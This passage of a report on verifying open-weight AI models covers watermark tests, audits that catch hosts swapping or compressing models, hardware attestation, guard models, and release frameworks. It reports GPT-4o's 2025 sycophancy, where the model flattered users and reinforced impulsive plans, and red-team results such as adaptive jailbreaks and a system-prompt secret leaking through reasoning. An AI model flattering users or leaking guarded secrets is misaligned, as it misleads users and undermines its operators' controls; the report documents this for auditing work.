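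*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a watermark by changing only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. The change favours similar words in passages with similar meanings, so the watermark can survive rewording. After paraphrasing, the detector still identified 91 per cent of texts from Llama 2 7B and 79 per cent from Mistral 7B, and quantization had almost no effect on detection. Fine-tuning Llama to follow instructions left detection at 100 per cent on news text but reduced it to 70 per cent on answers to instructions, which is what most people use such a model for.

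OpenStamp is awkward for an outside inspector because its detector needs the original, unmarked weights, which the developer has to keep private. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models, and anyone who had both sets of weights could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Its score also has no calibrated p-value, but an inspector could still measure the error rates by sending the developer's detection service a mixture of marked and unmarked texts without disclosing which is which.

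None of these methods has been shown to survive prolonged full fine-tuning on general text, and the durability experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

An inspector without the key or access to a detector can look for the watermark's side effects. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried this on Anthropic's closed Claude models. Anthropic says models it released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark that uses a secret key and the last few tokens to favour some words over others.

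A published test asks a model to finish many sentences by choosing one of four words. If a watermark is present, a given set of words just before the choice should push it in the same direction, however the sentence begins. Desyatirikov ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never detected the watermark. Experiments on a small open-weight model showed one way the test could miss a watermark. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the tokens just before it have already appeared. If the software counts the prompt as earlier text, a test that has the model repeat a sentence from the prompt examines the words that carry no mark.

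Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to compose the relevant tokens itself. On Fable, the average share of one word varied by 0.57 between endings, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and more often for some endings than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The share also varied by 0.59 on an unmarked Qwen model.

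Better evidence came by chance, because by November Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked too. When Desyatirikov repeated the test with the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 0.12 to 0.47, and its pattern closely matched Fable's. The other comparison model, Haiku 4.5, still showed no clear effect.

Failing to find a watermark this way is weak evidence that there isn't one. Testing is easier with downloaded weights, because the tester can compute the exact probability of each word. The most convincing test compares the same model with and without the watermark, but the developer has to supply the unmarked version.

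### What the law expects of an open-weight release

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, gave the older systems this extra time and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that content already in circulation before 2 August need not be marked retroactively. Separately, companies that use AI to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used it.

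The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. That article's duty to mark generated content applies to the provider of an AI system, and weights become a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes weights and also runs a chatbot has to mark the chatbot's output. If it publishes only the weights, the duty arguably falls on those who build services with them. A recital to the Act notes that developers can build marking into a model to help these providers comply.

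The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a watermark that disappears after fine-tuning doesn't in itself prove a breach. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the duty. Independent experts drew it up, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). A company's signature shows only what it has promised to do, so an inspector still has to test the output.

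California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't affect a model that only generates text. Under the version that the state adopted in October 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 to producers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free tool that detects it. If they license the system to others, the contract must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. A producer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then loses its legal permission to use the system, but any copy it has downloaded still works.

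From 1 January 2027, the Act also bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering for download a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This ban could matter more than the licence terms, because a platform can take down a derivative whose maker has removed the marking. California has already postponed the Act once, so an inspector should check the dates in the current text.

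China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. Services must show users a visible label in many cases and put a hidden one in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms that distribute content must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. These duties apply to services offered to the public in China, so publishing weights doesn't trigger them the way running a chatbot does.

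| Duty | What an inspector could test | Where |
|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable marking | Generate samples and run the provider's detector on them, before and after ordinary edits | The app or API |
| EU: disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Look for the notice | The published content |
| California: hidden disclosure and free detector | Generate images or recordings and submit them to the detector with unmarked ones | The producer's service and public tool |
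| California: licence terms | Read the licence for the required clause | The download page |
| California: hosting platforms, from 2027 | Download a listed model, run it as its instructions describe and check the output | The hosting platform |
| China: visible and hidden labels | Look for the label, then export the file and read its metadata | The service |
| China: checks by distributors | Upload a labelled file and see whether the platform tells users | The social media or video platform |

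Each of these tests starts from a known service, file or download page. An unmarked image found online is much weaker evidence of a breach. It might come from a service that broke the rules, a private copy of an open-weight model with marking switched off, or a compliant service whose user cropped the image and saved it without its metadata.

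## Checking a hosted service that runs a public model

Many people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which runs the model on its own processors and returns the text. The company can compress the weights, pass some requests to a cheaper model, add its own instructions, or leave out the filter that the developer recommended, all without telling users.

Anyone with the public weights can check a hosted service by running a reference copy of the model and comparing its answers with the service's. Users can't check a hash because they never see the service's files. For a closed model, the reference answers have to come from the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests companies that resell access to 16 models. Its reference answers came from official APIs for most of the models and from self-hosted copies for the open-weight GPT-OSS and Nemotron.

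### Comparing samples of answers

Language models pick words partly at random, so an honest service won't repeat the reference copy's answers. A tester has to compare many answers at once. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester sends 20 to 25 prompts to both the service and the reference copy, about ten times each, and calculates:

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

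Similarity is the average share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. If it is 0.24 within each set and 0.20 between them, the distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.08. To see whether chance could explain that distance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the distance is at least that large.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a service that differs) of 77.4 per cent against compressed or watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single company) from nine companies that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed; at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate used, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Each audit cost less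 than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together's passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.

A failed test shows that the outputs differ but not why. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, did. But Perplexity's answers also looked less varied than they should have been, which could happen if the service ignored the sampling settings the tester requested, even if it hadn't changed the model.

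### Catching a service that cheats on some requests

A company that wants to save money quietly might replace only one answer in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found that their adaptation of Gao and colleagues' test never caught this with 200 requests. They score each answer separately under the claimed model instead:

z = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal the model would expect) ÷ standard deviation

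Surprisal is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, so it is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Honest companies choose different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), repetition penalties and default instructions. These differences tend to shift all the scores together, so the test adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest configurations would normally produce.

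If an answer has a surprisal of 38, and the expected value under the model is 20 with a standard deviation of 5, its z is 3.6 and it counts as atypical. In one of the experiments, the limit was seven atypical answers in 200. An honest service with a 1 per cent rate of atypical answers would exceed that limit in about one in 1,000 audits. If the company replaces a tenth of its answers and 40 per cent of the replacements are atypical, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9 per cent, which is about ten answers in 200. The audit would flag this service about 77 per cent of the time.

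Mei and colleagues measured false alarm rates of at most 6.9 per cent on 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest. An audit of 200 requests cost at most $0.16 in API charges and required two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often the test flagged simulated cheating, with ordinary settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
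|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row shows a weakness in the audit, since a company could serve the previous release of the same model to a quarter of its customers and almost always pass. Services with 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit that used short answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise concludes that the chance of detecting 4-bit compression depends on the prompts and the model.

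Regular auditing also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, an honest service audited every week would fail three or four times a year. Repeating a failed audit helps if the failure was due to chance, but not if the cause is a lasting, legitimate difference in configuration.

Some newer tests need less text or measure something other than wording. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, because models differ in the answers they tend to give when asked for, say, a random number. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls, and this may matter more to a customer whose software acts on those calls.

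### Recomputing the answers

Most of the randomness disappears if the tester knows the seed, the number that starts the service's random-number generator. Common serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) run the service's finished answer through the reference weights once, add the same random numbers and check whether each token in the answer still has the highest total.

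Rounding errors prevent a perfect match. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always took the most probable token. With a shared seed, over 98 per cent of tokens still match. When a token differs, an honest service's token should be a close runner-up to the expected one. The test therefore measures how far behind it was and averages this over many tokens.

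On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method distinguished a service running 4-bit weights from an honest one with an AUROC above 99.9 per cent after 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's short-term store of intermediate results to 8 bits took thousands of tokens to detect. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still difficult to detect after 10,000 tokens when the honest baseline included several kinds of hardware.

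The tester needs a service that accepts a seed and uses a known sampling procedure. The seed doesn't matter at temperature zero, because the model always takes the top token. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public Llama 3.1 8B services with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The other three services' answers diverged further, but two of the three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

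A dishonest company could serve the right model only at temperature zero. More generally, a company that recognises an auditor's account or prompts can treat that auditor better, so auditors should use ordinary accounts and realistic prompts.

### Moonshot's checks on other companies

Developers have their own reasons to care, since a badly run copy makes their model look bad. Moonshot publishes a test for companies that host its Kimi models. The original version, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests and records whether the model decides to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. It compares these decisions with those of Moonshot's own API using an F1 score:

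F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also made. When Moonshot re-ran its own API on Kimi K2 Thinking, the combined score averaged only 76 per cent because the model's output varies between runs, so the company set the pass mark at 73. In November 2025 NovitaAI scored 72.22 and Chutes 68.10, both below the mark. A separate measure is the share of tool calls in the required format. On another Kimi model, Groq had a perfect format score but failed the combined score with 69.52 per cent, against a pass mark of 80. The vendor Together passed the combined score, with only 72 per cent of its calls in the required format.

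A service can give poor results even if its operator is honest. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to reproduce the results of Moonshot's API by running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The results were very different. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. The expanded test that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 therefore begins by checking that a service enforces the right settings. It then tests images, long answers, tool calls and coding. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

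Moonshot sells access to the same models as the vendors it grades, and it compares their tool calls with those from its own API. An independent tester can use the public weights as the reference instead, but has to run them at the right precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card says the model uses 4-bit weights by design, so finding 4-bit weights at a host would not suggest that the host had degraded the model.

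### What a chip can sign

Hardware attestation relies on a signature instead of statistical evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the processor can then sign a report containing this hash, and that the signature traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The report should also include a fresh random number from the user and the key of the encrypted connection. Otherwise the company could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

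This identifies the program but not the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how the server program can also hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the signed evidence. For an open-weight model, the user can compare that hash with the hash of the published files. The graphics processor needs attestation too. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), this covers the chip's identity, its firmware version and whether it supports confidential computing.

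If all this works, the user knows which code loaded which weights. The user still has to trust the chip makers' keys and firmware. Someone also has to confirm that the server's source code builds into the program with the reported hash, and read that code, because a program that sends every tenth request elsewhere would still get a valid signature.

Physical access is a bigger worry, because a hosting company with its own data centre has physical access to the machine and is also the party whose claim the user wants to check. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to properties of models on Intel and NVIDIA chips, leaves physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing out of scope. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that chip designers have given up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed.

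Confidential computing slows models only slightly if engineers set the system up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3 per cent when running models on eight-processor B200 servers, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

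A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a normal server takes to process the prompt. Such systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Its output can differ from that of the version the service runs, so an honest company may be unable to produce a proof.

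### Whether the safeguards are on

A service can run the correct weights without a filter. To test for a filter, a verifier can send the same harmful requests to the service and to a copy of the model with no filter or system prompt. Suppose the copy complies with 40 of 200 requests and the service with four. The difference could come from a filter, a strict system prompt or fine-tuned weights. It therefore makes sense to test the model's identity first, using harmless prompts that a filter would let through.

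The verifier should also distinguish blocks by the service from refusals by the model. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, made this distinction when Moonshot's service stopped three prompts before they reached Kimi. The study also shows why the verifier should read more than the final answer. The testers planted a secret in the system prompt and asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to compare it with another value. The final answer didn't reveal the secret, but the model's reasoning, which the same API returned, contained it in full.

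Fixed test sets can also make a service look better than it is. Kimi K2.6 scored 94 out of 100 on public benchmarks, but 58 when an AI attacker adapted its approach after each failure. The 58 is a rough estimate because the attacker made only about a dozen attempts in each category.

| Control | What an outsider can test | What only the deployer's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Whether the service blocks requests that the bare model answers | Which filter runs, its settings and when it was off |
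| System prompt | Whether the public weights, given the stated prompt, produce similar answers | Earlier versions and the dates of changes |
| Logging | Very little | What staff record, how long they keep it and who reads it |
| Age limits | Whether a test account with an age below the limit gets through | How often the age check is wrong about real users |
| Incident handling | Whether anyone answers a report, and how quickly | What staff did about it and about earlier incidents |

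Hidden system prompts can often be detected. One service documents that it adds its own prompt, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. If the deployer publishes the prompt, a tester can add it to the reference copy and run the comparison again.

A verifier can test a service's logging by sending requests that contain unusual strings, noting the times, and later asking an auditor with access to the logs to find them. If any are missing, the logging is incomplete. Finding them all shows that the service recorded those requests, but not that staff look at the logs. A promise to delete logs is harder to check because the deployer could keep another copy.

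The verifier also has to check the right company for each control. An app may send its users' messages to a separate host, and either company could run the filter. The non-profit Partnership on AI suggests in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that app developers give users ways to report problems. Age checks usually have to happen in the app, since a host that sees only an API key may know nothing about the user.

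A passing result applies only to the service tested, at the address tested, on the dates of the test. It doesn't apply to other companies that run the same weights. A marketplace such as OpenRouter may send one customer's requests to several hosts, so a tester using one should select a single host for each test and record its name.

### Guard models

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Downloading it confirms that Meta released it, but doesn't show whether a particular chatbot uses it. To find out, a tester could run the guard locally and collect its mistakes, especially harmless prompts that it flags. If the chatbot blocks the same harmless prompts, it probably uses that guard. If the chatbot doesn't block them, the deployer may have changed the threshold or chosen another filter.

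In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to get firmer evidence. Their program passes an AI agent's answers through a public guard inside Amazon's protected hardware and returns a signed report covering the guard's code, the user's request and the answer. The checks caught all ten attempts to alter the guard's code and all 100 attempts to change an answer afterwards. The system increased response times by an average of 34 per cent.

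Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. A malicious deployer can also test harmful text against the public guard model until some gets through.

In the experiment, the program sent its text to Llama Guard through an outside API, so the signature showed that the program had called the guard but not which weights the guard used. To close this further gap, the deployer would have to run the guard on attested hardware too and include the hash of its weights in the signed report.

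## Controls that depend on restricted access, and their substitutes

The owner of a closed model can check users' identities, monitor misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model because every request passes through its servers. Once a model's weights are public, licences, download platforms and hosting companies have to partly replace these controls, and a verifier needs to know how far each one does so.

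### Eight controls and what can replace them

| Control | Evidence on a closed service | After release | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Whether a test applicant with false documents gets an account | Downloaders need no account with the developer | Approval before download; checks by hosting companies |
| Misuse monitoring | Whether staff react to an auditor's suspicious requests | Private copies send no data back | Monitoring by hosts; a public channel for reports |
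| Rate limits | How many requests a test account can send before the service refuses more | The user's hardware sets the limit | Limits at hosts; the cost of processors |
| Account bans | Whether a banned tester can return under a new email address | A ban has no effect on a private copy | Bans by hosts and platforms; ending the licence |
| Enforced filters | Which test prompts the service blocks | Anyone can leave the filter out | A published guard model |
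| Patching | Results on the same test before and after the patch | Old copies keep the flaw | A corrected version and a public warning |
| Withdrawal | Whether the old version still answers | Old copies keep working | Removing the download page and asking hosts to stop |
| Protection from theft | Access logs, security audits and simulated break-ins | Nobody needs to steal a public file | Protecting weights before release, and versions that stay private |

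On a closed service, an auditor can measure a rate limit in minutes. Identity checks take more work to test, because one refused application reveals little about how often the check fails. If a company wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false applications, an auditor who submits 20 has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing them all refused (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The auditor should agree the test with the company beforehand, since applying under a false name may be illegal.

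Rate limits matter most against attackers who need many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts per task for their hacking version of gpt-oss-120b. If a service allowed 20 attempts a day, that many would take more than 18 days, and its staff might notice. An attacker who runs the model on their own machines is limited only by the speed of the hardware.

Tse and colleagues point out that updates to an open-weight model work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. An attacker can keep using the old version. An inspector can measure part of that adoption by testing which version each of the main hosting companies runs, but cannot test private copies.

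Developers can't enforce a filter on other people's machines, but they can make a good one easy to use. TechInformed describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight safety classifiers that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss. A deployer writes a safety policy, and the model classifies text under that policy and returns its reasoning, which an auditor can read later. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time required may make it impractical to check every message.

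Theft is the hardest of these to verify, even on a closed service. A lineage test could identify stolen weights if the thieves published them, but if the thieves kept them private, the only evidence might be in the company's logs. A developer that publishes one model still needs security. OpenAI, for instance, has to protect the copies of gpt-oss that it trained not to refuse requests, because those copies would save an attacker a lot of work. Developers that sign their models must also protect the signing keys.

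### What monitoring misses

Even the owner of a closed service cannot see everything. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) describes the problems that practitioners meet when they monitor AI systems in use, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

Several of the problems concern access to information. A company that sells a model to other businesses may not know how those businesses' customers use it unless somebody passes the information on, which privacy commitments can prevent. Employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. If a system runs across many machines, its logs may be scattered across them.

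More data would not solve all of this. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, can't show for certain why someone made a request. A question about a software flaw, for example, could come from an attacker or from the person fixing it. Workshop participants said many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service at all.

Rao and colleagues quote a participant who called open weights "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This is one practitioner's opinion, not a NIST finding, though several of the papers they reviewed also describe the difficulty of tracking a model with no central operator. The report does not estimate how much misuse goes undetected on open or closed models.

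An auditor of a closed service could estimate how much misuse the staff catch by planting, say, 100 suspicious requests and counting how many they flag. For an open-weight model, the same test works only at the companies that host it. Suppose hosts handle 60 per cent of a model's use and catch 80 per cent of the misuse on their own servers. They would catch 48 per cent of all misuse if it were equally common on hosted and private copies, and less if abusers preferred private copies, as they probably would. Nobody can measure the hosts' share of use, because private use leaves no central record.

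### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o depended on being able to monitor the model's use and withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

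Testing before the launch had not stopped OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It noticed the problem because it could see how people were using the model, and could fix it because everyone was using the copy on its servers.

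With gpt-oss, OpenAI would have had neither advantage, and it acknowledges in the model card that it can't revoke access after release. For an accidental fault like the one in GPT-4o, it could publish corrected weights or recommend a new system prompt, but each deployer would decide whether to use them. Five days passed between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the end of the rollback. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month, people would have downloaded a faulty model about 500,000 times in that time. The number of users would differ, since one machine can download the same model repeatedly.

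### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 attempts to rewrite a safety policy for developers without this kind of control. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and three for Z.ai. The framework applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the best available models in dangerous abilities. It leaves out loss of control over AI because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse.

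A new framework for models with public weights adapts a general one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. At each stage, the new framework identifies protocols that assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release, marks where each fails for public weights, and proposes a version that doesn't rely on such control. For models of intermediate risk, for example, the general framework relies on identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model. None of these controls work once the weights are public, so the new framework relies more on measures before release, such as filtering the training data and tampering with a test copy, and on hosting platforms afterwards.

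A verifier can apply the same method to any company's safety policy by asking whether the company could still keep each promise if someone else were running the model on their own computer.

#### Lower thresholds

The general framework has red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. Tse and colleagues keep both but want a wider margin of safety for open-weight models. They recommend judging that margin by the conditions in which people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

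Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore say that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

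Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for open models but don't say how much lower. If the threshold for a closed model were 60 on some hazard test, the threshold for an open one would be below 60, but the framework gives an inspector no way to choose between 55 and 30. It is also unclear which score to compare with the threshold. Tse and colleagues define it for the model as released, but they also ask developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning. The two scores can differ greatly, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with the largest Llama model.

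Accounting for society's resilience creates another difficulty. Tse and colleagues write that a capability could be acceptable in one society and not in another, but published weights reach every country on the same day.

#### Three zones

| Zone | When it applies | Decision | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered | Publish the weights with documentation, then monitor feedback | The result of tampering with a downloaded copy |
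| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged release, approved downloads, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer considers publication | Who has access, and whether the restrictions work |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release | Whether the weights are available, but not why |

Open weights change the framework most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can hold a risky model there indefinitely behind monitoring and filters. An open-weight developer can do something similar only temporarily, through staged release, which normally ends with publication of the weights. The risks that justified the restrictions then return, unless new evidence or better defences have moved the model into the green zone. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend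 only responses by the wider ecosystem.

The framework also ties the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures. The leading open-weight models trail by several months, which doesn't fit any of these categories exactly, so their developers have some freedom to choose which level of testing to apply.

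Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing weights. The framework's example of careful release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, and the evidence that this release was careful is a statement by the company. This doesn't invalidate the framework's reasoning, much of which would make releases harder. But the framework has no numerical thresholds, so nobody could use it to show that Z.ai had released a model it should have held back.

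### Staged release

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as early as 2019 because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Murati worked at OpenAI then and now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a plan for the company's future releases. Trusted defenders would get access first, to look for weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before any decision to publish the weights. The company recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and says the process need not end in publication.

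Hosted fine-tuning, an intermediate stage in this plan, lets users train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. It carries more risk than ordinary API access because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. Thinking Machines runs such a service, called Tinker, so its recommendation also favours its own product.

While a release is in its restricted stages, outsiders can see whether an API is on sale and whether the public can join, and the organisations that the developer names as testers can confirm whether they had access and for how long. Thinking Machines names Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research as testers of Inkling. It also fine-tuned copies of the model to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight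 models. It did not include the scores in its post, but anyone can now repeat the fine-tuning on the published weights.

After publication, a verifier can also check whether the published model is the one that people tested. The simplest way is for the developer to give testers a hash of the weights at the start of each stage. Otherwise, users who saved answers from the API can run the same prompts through the published weights and compare the two sets statistically. If the developer changes the model between stages, which it may have good reasons to do, earlier results don't automatically apply. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change, including a change in the mode of release.

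It is much harder to confirm what the developer learned during a release stage, because the evidence is in its usage logs. A trial without incidents is also weak evidence of safety. Vetted defenders have little reason to attack anyone, and a criminal who expects to get the weights in two months has good reason to stay off a monitored service until then.

Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should stop the process and how to measure whether society is ready. Unless a developer answers these questions in advance, a verifier can confirm that the stages took place but not that they influenced the decision. A developer could make that influence checkable by publishing the conditions that would stop the process, or a hash of them, before the first stage.

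### Licences, use policies and model cards

Developers who can't control users can still tell them what is allowed. Besides the model card, a release may come with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and a licence, which sets legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 to see how often developers provide these documents.

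| What came with the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

More popular models were no better documented. Download counts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a model card. Counting keywords can overstate documentation, since a card can mention cybersecurity without reporting a test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain only a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and omit what the developer tested and when the safeguards failed.

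Usage policies can also conflict with a model's licence. About 61 per cent of the 500 models sampled had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without requiring them to accept anything, and its conditions for redistribution don't limit what people may use the work for. A separate policy that forbids certain uses therefore contradicts the licence, which may override it. OpenAI released gpt-oss with both Apache 2.0 and a usage policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19 per cent of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

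Users need notice of the terms because US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. The licence itself may also be legally uncertain, since these licences rely on copyright and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Custom licences such as Meta's for Llama include the use policy, which avoids the contradiction between the two, but the developer still has to discover a breach before it can act.

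Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 license with a use policy attached, and a standard safety card. The card would state which models a release came from (including any whose answers it was trained on), where its safety training came from, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. An inspector could check the behavior under misuse directly from the weights. Lineage tests could check some of the source models, but they can't detect distillation, which is training on another model's answers.

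Chae and colleagues accept that developers would describe themselves favourably and that nobody could enforce the licences across so many countries and users. They suggest that outside audits could test the cards, and that warnings at download, reputation and sanctions by platforms could influence people courts will not reach. They offer no evidence that these measures reduce misuse, and list measuring the effect as future work.

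#### How far restrictions survive

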